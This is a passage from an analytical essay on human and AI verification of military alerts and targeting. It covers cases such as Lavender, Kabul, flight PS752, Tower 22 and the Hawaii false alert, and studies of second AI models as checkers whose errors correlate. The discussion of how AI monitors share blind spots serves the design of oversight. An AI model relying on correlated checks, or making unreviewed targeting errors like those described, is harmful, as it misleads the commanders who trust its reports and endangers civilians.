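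The Navy found that Aegis supplied correct measurements but the crew had to interpret them. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. These findings support a narrower claim than that of Kahn and colleagues, who describe the incident as a crew rejecting a machine that had correctly identified an airliner. A second reviewer, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. He later wrote that he had not considered it a threat, but his judgment did not stop the launch.

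During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid, and say that established practice favoured the automated settings. British investigators found that the battery that hit the Tornado lacked its own communications equipment, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The crew could have held fire, but they had almost no evidence to justify doing so against what looked like an incoming missile.

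Accounts of Israel's Lavender system disagree about whether reviewers took time to check its targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and that an earlier manual check had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

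The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They rely on a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. But commanders could have both accepted low confidence and allowed hasty checks. The army has published no review records that would settle the matter.

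If the officers' account is right, the check could hardly have caught an error, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't show whether he is a militant. A short check is tempting because it saves so much time. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same list would occupy about 20 analysts for a year.

An American strike team misidentified a target in Kabul on 29 August 2021 despite watching it for about eight hours. Its drones followed a white Toyota Corolla because the team had intelligence that Islamic State would use such a car in an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers that observers took for explosives apparently held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force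 inspector general who reviewed the strike, blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He said that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice.

Eight hours of video contained little useful evidence because a bomber and an aid worker can both load containers, stop at offices and pick up passengers. If the observers saw eight such actions and thought each was 1.5 times as likely if the driver was a bomber, they would raise the odds that he was one 26-fold. If an aid worker was just as likely to do all these things, the odds should not have changed. Finding out who used the office he visited would have been more useful than watching the car for another hour.

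### The case that human review works

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, defends the present system in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He writes that software sorts and ranks information, then analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides. Army doctrine leaves approval and the acceptable level of risk to commanders. He thinks flawed intelligence, not AI, probably caused the Minab strike.

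Fecteau is right that a person approved the target, which matters for deciding who is responsible. But a doctrine that specifies who must approve a strike doesn't show that the approver is likely to notice a mistake. By his own account, people validated the Minab target with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, so the procedure he describes was followed and failed. He also warns that reviewers may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

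Better support for human review comes from the duty officers of June 1980, who disbelieved NORAD's false data within minutes, and from the cadets, who usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Both groups could look at the evidence directly. The case for human review is strong when reviewers have that access, but much weaker when a lawyer or commander receives a finished target description.

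No armed force seems to publish how many of its software's proposals its reviewers reject. The number would be hard to interpret anyway, since a 99% approval rate could result from very good software or from reviewers not looking closely.

### A second AI model as checker

A second AI model can review every alert without getting tired. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking by a model from another family is often more useful than self-checking.

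Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material, in a fresh session, plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

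Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

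Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The table gives the results on 400 pairs of answers, with the number of independent judges calculated from the earlier formula for correlated sources.

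| Judges | Average accuracy | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The small models add independence, but they are wrong so often that the full panel does slightly worse than the three best models. On a second set of questions, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time, below the three models' average of 71%.

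Adding more models to a review panel soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. The expected rate, based on correlations between pairs of models, was only about 2%, so a buyer who tests reviewers two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail together.

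How far two models' errors overlap depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks. But Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured a correlation of 0.74 between older versions of the same two models on 568 forecasting questions. The average across all pairs of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o was 0.77, and overlapping training data may be one reason. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Forecasting differs from verifying a reported event, but a second model with the same bias towards yes would be a poor check on false alarms.

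None of these studies used military alerts, so an armed force would have to measure the overlap on its own false alarms. It should also consider giving the second model different data. In the earlier example, about 114 of 1,000 target records were wrong after ten years without reassessment. A second model that reads only those records will repeat all 114 errors, because it will correctly read outdated entries such as "barracks". If another program compared each record with recent images and public maps, detected 60% of the changes, and wrongly flagged 5% of the unchanged sites, it would find about 68 of the 114 errors and raise about 44 false flags. An analyst could check those 112 sites instead of all 1,000. The program could even use the same model as the original software, since the gain comes from the images and maps.

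A second model reviewing an alert can be wrong even if it looks things up. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access and found that only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. The models whose answers sounded most relevant tended to be less accurate, so a fluent explanation is no reason to trust a review. Manrique and colleagues expect models that consult authoritative sources to do better, but they cite earlier research in which commercial legal tools that did so still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. The second model's sources must also be independent of the first's.

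### Remedies and their evidence

A reviewer who judges the raw evidence before seeing the machine's answer can't simply adopt that answer. An analyst who saw a recent picture of the Minab school without its label might have recognised a school. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision, than when it merely explained its advice. Participants liked these versions less. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review that also favours designs that make people verify the output. Kahn's experiment can't show how much this helps, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. The method also takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task, so a command may have to reserve it for strikes and other irreversible actions.

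The evidence is weaker for appointing a dissenter to argue that the alert is wrong. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended that strike teams include someone to challenge their assumptions. Experiments by Nemeth and colleagues (2001) suggest that a person assigned to disagree stimulates less original thinking than one who really disagrees. Israeli military intelligence has kept a devil's-advocate unit since the surprise attack of 1973, and it did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023, though one failure can't show whether the unit helps on average. A dissenter at Kabul would have needed evidence, such as the name of the aid group, and the right to delay the launch while somebody checked it.

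Showing the age and origin of the data takes little effort. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask how a system's data were collected and how often anyone updates them. They also want a system's use clearly limited to tasks it has passed tests for, because operators tend to use general-purpose chatbots for other tasks. The advice is sensible, but they don't measure its effect on errors.

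People do respond to such information. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the civilians' rate was nearly the same in both cases. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the claim of extensive testing made cadets more willing to follow an adviser that was no better. A date is harder to get wrong than a claim of thorough testing, but a reviewer can still ignore it, as CNN's sources said commanders did before the strikes on Iran.

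A supervisor can measure a reviewer's performance directly by planting false alerts or outdated records in the normal workload and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The practice may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching simulated luggage images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good system face the same difficulty because errors are rare.

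A short test proves little. If a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a command needs to plant 59 errors, and the reviewer must catch them all. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every misspelled place name may still pass a record that is correct in every detail except that the building has become a school. The same test works for an AI reviewer, as Song's experiment shows, and for a person and a model working together.

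Supervisors have to keep test cases out of live operations, so each one needs a hidden mark that lets the system block it before it reaches a strike list or a commander's screen. NORAD had no such barrier in November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on its live warning screens.

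## What is dropped when minutes remain

Fresh images, second opinions and appointed dissenters all take time, and an alert may leave very little. Commanders can work out how much they would have before any alert arrives. They start with the time from the beginning of the event until action would be useless, and subtract what the other steps need:

time for checking = time until action is useless − detection − transmission − decision − execution

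The table applies this to three cases. The four minutes given for the drone is the time between a radar return and the explosion at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, in January 2024. The other figures are assumptions.

| | Incoming drone | Strike list of 1,000 targets | Diplomatic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until action is useless | 4 minutes | 96 hours | 15 hours |
| Detection, or compiling the list | 30 seconds | 12 hours | 15 minutes |
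| Transmission | 15 seconds | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Decision | 15 seconds | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Execution | 2 minutes | 36 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Left for checking | 1 minute | 36 hours | 9 hours |

In one minute an operator can do little more than turn a camera towards the object or ask whether a friendly aircraft is due. Warning time depends heavily on the object's speed. According to The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense Scare*, a light plane covers 30 miles in less than 15 minutes and a subsonic jet in less than four. To give four minutes' warning of a light plane flying two miles a minute, a radar must detect it eight miles away. A jet would cross those eight miles in about a minute, which is less time than the soldiers need to reach the bunkers. That leaves no time for checking, so the only useful decisions are those made beforehand,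 such as where the soldiers sleep.

Suppose 50 analysts each work 12 hours a day on the strike list. In 36 hours each works 18 hours, for a total of 900 hours, or 54 minutes per target. That is roughly enough for a quick first check, but far short of the eight hours a full check takes. Postponing the strikes by two days would raise the time available to 126 minutes per target.

The diplomatic case assumes an attack at 7 p.m. and a meeting of ministers at 10 the next morning. If the foreign minister wants to accuse someone on the 9 p.m. news, that leaves two hours, and the other steps alone need six. The minister would have to skip the checks and most of the consultation with allies, or say only that the government has seen the reports and is looking into them.

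Checking can also continue during the action, as long as someone can still undo it. Soldiers can run for the bunkers while the operator looks at the camera, which gives the operator three minutes instead of one. Planners can keep checking targets while crews prepare the aircraft, which doubles their time from 36 hours to 72, if someone can still remove a target at the last moment. A crew firing an air-defence missile gains very little this way because it can't undo the shot.

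### Who sets the deadline, and which checks go first

Nobody at a base can delay an incoming drone, but governments choose the other two deadlines in the table. A government may have good reasons, such as surprise, for starting a war on a certain day, but it can still change the day. The pressure to condemn an attack before other governments do, or to hit a certain number of targets on the first day, comes from ambition. Some deadlines depend on both physics and policy. A missile's flight time is fixed, for example, but it limits a president's time to decide only if the plan is to launch before the missile lands.

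Staff can sort these cases by asking who could extend the deadline and what harm the extension would do. It helps to ask early, because faster software doesn't by itself leave more time for checking. Pentagon planners had such software before the strikes on Iran and still had only days to review the targets.

There seems to be no study of which checks people drop first under pressure. The known cases suggest this order:

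1. Reviews that no rule requires, such as the civilian-harm review that the Minab site never had.
2. Questions to people outside the organisation, who may not answer in time.
3. A second, independent source.
4. Approval from a higher command.
5. The operator's own careful look at the screen.

This order is nearly the reverse of what a commander should want. Checking with outsiders and independent sources adds the most new evidence, while approval from a superior who sees only the operator's summary adds almost none. Approval probably lasts longer because somebody can be punished for skipping it, while nobody notices if an officer doesn't make a phone call.

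### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner, flight PS752, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran's forces were expecting an American counter-strike. World of Aviation reports that they raised their alert level at around 4:00 a.m., which made the military responsible for authorising departures, and that the military cleared PS752 at 6:10. The armed forces therefore already had the information needed to identify the aircraft.

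The unit had recently moved, and nobody had realigned its radar. Iran's July 2020 account put the error at 107 degrees, according to DW, and its final report put it at 105. *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by the Government of Canada's Forensic Team, concludes that the misalignment probably changed the airliner's apparent direction on the operator's display. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but would have appeared to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

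Iran's procedure required the operator to contact a coordination centre, which would verify the target and approve the shot. According to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*, Iran's investigators found that the crew could not communicate with their command centre and fired twice without approval. The crew should have held fire until they had approval, but the launcher evidently did not require it.

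Canada's investigators criticize Iran for blaming only the operator. They argue that his immediate superiors should have noticed a 105-degree error, because the unit had very likely consulted them about earlier flights from the same airport. If so, those flights would also have appeared in the wrong direction. Comparing one of them with its known route would have exposed the fault before PS752 took off, when nobody had to decide within seconds. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, adds that a joint civil-military centre had access to PS752's flight details and to civilian radar data. Iran has not shown whether any of this information reached the missile unit.

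Neither account is complete. Iran was investigating its own forces. The Canadian team had no logs of the earlier consultations and inferred them from Iran's stated procedures. The team also doubted that the misalignment could have happened the way Iran described. But in both accounts, the operator needed approval and fired without it.

The operator also needed far more certainty than he could have had. Suppose a real cruise missile would have killed 20 people in Tehran, and the object might instead have been an airliner with 176 people on board. Counting only deaths, firing was justified only if the probability that it was a missile exceeded 176 / (176 + 20), or about 90%. He could hardly be that sure about an unidentified object seen by one radar near an international airport. Iran could have kept airliners off his screen by closing the airspace for a few hours. The pressure on him came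 partly from the decision to keep the airport open.

### Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba

Four years later, a crew in Jordan made the opposite mistake. On 28 January 2024 a militia's drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70.

The explanation for why the drone wasn't stopped changed twice. The day after the attack, Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston (2024), in *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan possibly confused with American drone*, cited two US officials who said the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning from a mission. The following week, an official cited in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* said it had probably flown too low to be detected. The Army's own investigation, as Stars and Stripes (2025) describes it, fully supports neither version.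 The radar picked up an unknown object at 5:31 a.m., but the watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed, and nobody assessed the other object as a threat before it exploded at 5:35.

The crew members gave investigators another account, saying they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The radar could not classify what it detected, and higher command had turned down the base's request for a better one. The militia may also have timed the attack for when the crew would be watching the landing.

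The crew could order everyone into the bunkers without identifying the object. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a report that a militia channel on Telegram was discussing a drone attack in the area. The post and a radar return that could be a bird were each weak evidence, but together they justified waking people up, since a needless trip to the bunkers does little harm. The second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant", an instruction that required no specific action.

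Investigators concluded that the attack was most likely preventable. An enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge that night, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The night shift lasted 12 hours, and the investigators also blamed exhaustion. Most of the 350 people were asleep. Many could have reached cover within four minutes, but it is uncertain whether all of them could have.

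Soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait took shelter but left it too soon. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an alarm sent them to the bunkers at 7:00 a.m. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that loudspeakers announced "all clear" at about 9:38. Roughly 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them. No radar had detected it and no alarm sounded. KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that soldiers heard the drone for about ten seconds before it hit.

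An "all clear" also needs evidence, and an empty screen provides almost none if the sensors can't detect the drone. But the soldiers could not have stayed in bunkers for the whole war. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect them. Several soldiers disagreed, telling investigators or reporters that the port had little defence against drones. Commanders could have released people in small groups, or kept the exposed command post empty for longer. The public part of the report is too redacted to show whether anyone considered either option.

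Less than a day after the drone hit the port, Kuwaiti forces made the same kind of error as the crew near Tehran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that they mistakenly shot down three American fighters during Iranian air attacks and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the shots probably came from a Kuwaiti fighter. No public evidence shows that the deaths at the port made anyone quicker to fire. The port strike and the shootdown still show that a general order to be more careful, or more aggressive, is a poor remedy because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

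### Withdrawing the Hawaii alert

On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state an alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. He said he had believed the attack was real. WEIS Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real* reports that he selected the template for a live alert and then clicked through a prompt asking whether he was sure. Because he was sure, the prompt could not have caught his mistake, but a colleague who knew about the drill could have.

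The agency discovered the error almost immediately but then took more than half an hour to correct it through the same system. The times below come from the Congressional Research Service (2018), except the time of the call to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which comes from ABC7.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The agency sends the alert |
| 8:10 | Officials receive it on their own phones and begin to cancel it |
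| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, posts "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:30 | The agency reaches FEMA |
| 8:45 | A correction goes out through the alert system |

The Hawaii National Guard quickly verified that there had been no launch by calling US Pacific Command. Gabbard then called the Guard and told the public before the agency did. Deciding who could withdraw the alert, and how, took longer because staff believed they had to consult FEMA before sending another message and had no plan for a false alert. People who didn't follow the right social media accounts waited 38 minutes for the correction, longer than a land-based missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States.

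The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system, investigated. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes the FCC's finding that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay. The problem went beyond one agency, since the FCC noted later in 2018 that its rules did not require state alert plans to cover how to prevent or correct false alerts. In the FCC's Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), an official warned that such errors can make people distrust the next, possibly real, warning. That seems likely, although the official raised it as a concern and gave no measurement.

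### Matching the action to the confidence

An officer with an unconfirmed alert has options between ignoring it and launching a strike. He can collect more information, quietly raise readiness, send people to shelter, or move forces where the other side can see them. When time is short, the usual approach is to take the step that the evidence already supports and keep checking the alert before taking the next one.

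In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning from an AI system. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before anyone understands what is happening? Here is one way to answer them for the five actions.

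| Action | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more | Sometimes, as with surveillance flights | Yes | No | No |
| Raise readiness quietly | Only through a leak or interception | Yes | No | A little, as crews tire |
| Take shelter | Often, but hard to mistake for an attack | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Move forces visibly | Yes | Slowly | Often, to allies | Yes |
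| Strike | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the earlier example of an attack on a base, the unconfirmed alert has an 8.7% chance of being true, which is enough to justify the first three actions if they have little downside. One independent confirmation raises the chance to 81%, which may justify moving forces but is below the 95% needed in that example for a retaliatory strike.

Phua warns mainly about the actions in the middle of this range. A government needs less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret an event, so precautions usually come first, and the other side then has to interpret them. It may read a deployment as preparation for war and extra surveillance as a search for targets. Talks with allies can look like the start of a coalition.

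The threshold for acting can include this risk. Suppose moving forces needlessly causes a loss of 1 unit and failing to move them before a real attack causes a loss of 20, with no other risks. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so an alert with an 8.7% chance of being true is enough. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an opponent who had planned nothing will mistake the move for an attack and respond with force, causing a further loss of 100 units. The expected loss from a needless move rises to 6 and the threshold to 6/26, or about 23%, so the same alert no longer justifies moving forces.

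The opponent's reaction can also look like confirmation. If country A disperses its aircraft after a false alert, country B may put its air defences on alert, and A's software will flag this as preparation for war. An analyst who treats this as a second, independent sign is making a form of circular reporting error, because A's own precaution caused it. Staff can guard against this by logging the time of each visible step they take and giving less weight to any activity by the opponent that began afterwards.

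Phua gives no case in which an AI alert led to this. In his main example, China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments took precautions while China's intentions were unclear, but he says it was not an AI crisis. He also treats visibility mostly as a danger, though it can deter an attacker who depends on surprise by showing that the defenders are ready. His questions are most useful for identifying what a precaution commits a government to, and a commander still has to judge how the opponent will interpret it.

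### When acting unconfirmed is right

Waiting for confirmation is a mistake when the action protects people, can be reversed, and would come too late if it had to wait for a check. Taking shelter at Tower 22 met all three conditions. Phua accepts that delay may carry unacceptable risks in some crises and that faster warning can strengthen deterrence.

A strong argument for firing at an unidentified object is that a ship's crew may all die if they wait for approval while a real missile approaches. An enemy who knows that the crew must call headquarters can also exploit that rule by jamming the line. This argument is strongest where almost nothing innocent could be hit, such as in closed airspace over a battlefield, and where the weapon destroys only the incoming object. It is weak near an open international airport, and weaker still for a strike on a building, because the building will usually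 still be there the next day.

Even harmless precautions can be ordered too often. Suppose the radar at a base like Tower 22 shows five unexplained objects a night, and the crew orders everyone to shelter for 20 minutes each time. The soldiers would lose 100 minutes of sleep every night, and some would soon stay in bed. Under a narrower rule, the crew would order shelter only when an unidentified object approaches the base within 12 hours of a specific threat. That rule would have covered the attack on Tower 22 without sending soldiers to shelter for most birds on most nights.

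### Designs prepared in advance

No published trial seems to have tested a rule meant to protect verification when time is short. The best evidence comes from investigations that blamed a disaster on the lack of such a rule, but they don't show how well one would have worked.

The minimum checks that nobody may waive have to fit into the time available, or crews will ignore them. A missile unit near an airport could ask whether a departure is due and whether a neighbouring unit sees the object in the same direction, then request approval to fire. The shootdown of flight PS752 shows that a written rule can fail when it is needed. A lock that keeps the launcher from firing without a code from the command centre would be stronger, but the unit could not fire if an attacker cut its communications. A reasonable compromise is to lock the launcher while civilian aircraft are flying and unlock it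 once the airspace is closed.

**A named person who can stop the action.** The findings at Tower 22 support giving clear authority to someone who is awake and in the room. Anyone on watch should be able to order people to shelter, and anyone in the chain of command should be able to halt a strike, but only a few people should be able to approve one. After the attack, the Army assigned more leaders to the base, cut the night shift to eight hours and increased training. These changes are sensible, but no public results show whether crews now react faster.

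**Expiry times on approvals.** The facts behind an approval go out of date at different speeds. If a suspect has a 2% chance of leaving a house each minute, the chance that he is still there after 30 minutes is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. An approval to strike him there should lapse within minutes unless someone has him in view, while an approval to strike a runway could last for months. The same rule would help with precautions, such as the needless launch of the American airborne command post in June 1980. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of expiry times, so the case for them rests on reasoning like this.

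Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were flying to help the USS Liberty, a damaged American ship. A hotline is most useful for this kind of message, which explains a visible action before the other side has to guess its purpose.

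As with a call to a base, a hotline is much more useful for requesting a fact, such as the launch site and planned path of a test rocket, than for asking whether an attack is under way, which a government would deny in either case. The information also has to reach the people watching the screens. Norway had told Russia in advance about the research rocket of January 1995, but the notice never got to the radar crew. The other side may also not take the call, as when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

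The evidence is strongest for rules on withdrawing alerts, because the Hawaii timeline separates the minutes spent finding the error from those spent correcting it. An agency should have a correction written in advance, permission to send it without asking anyone else, and a duty to use every channel that carried the alert. It should also distinguish "the alert was false", which requires proof of the error, such as a call to the command that watches for launches, from "the danger has passed", which requires sensors able to detect the danger. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba did not have such sensors.

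Automated delivery makes an alert harder to withdraw, because one program may have passed it to dozens of others before a person reads it. Each alert therefore needs an identifier that stays with every copy and every summary built on it, so that one correction can reach them all. A command can test this by sending a clearly marked practice alert, withdrawing it, and counting how many screens still show it as live ten minutes later.
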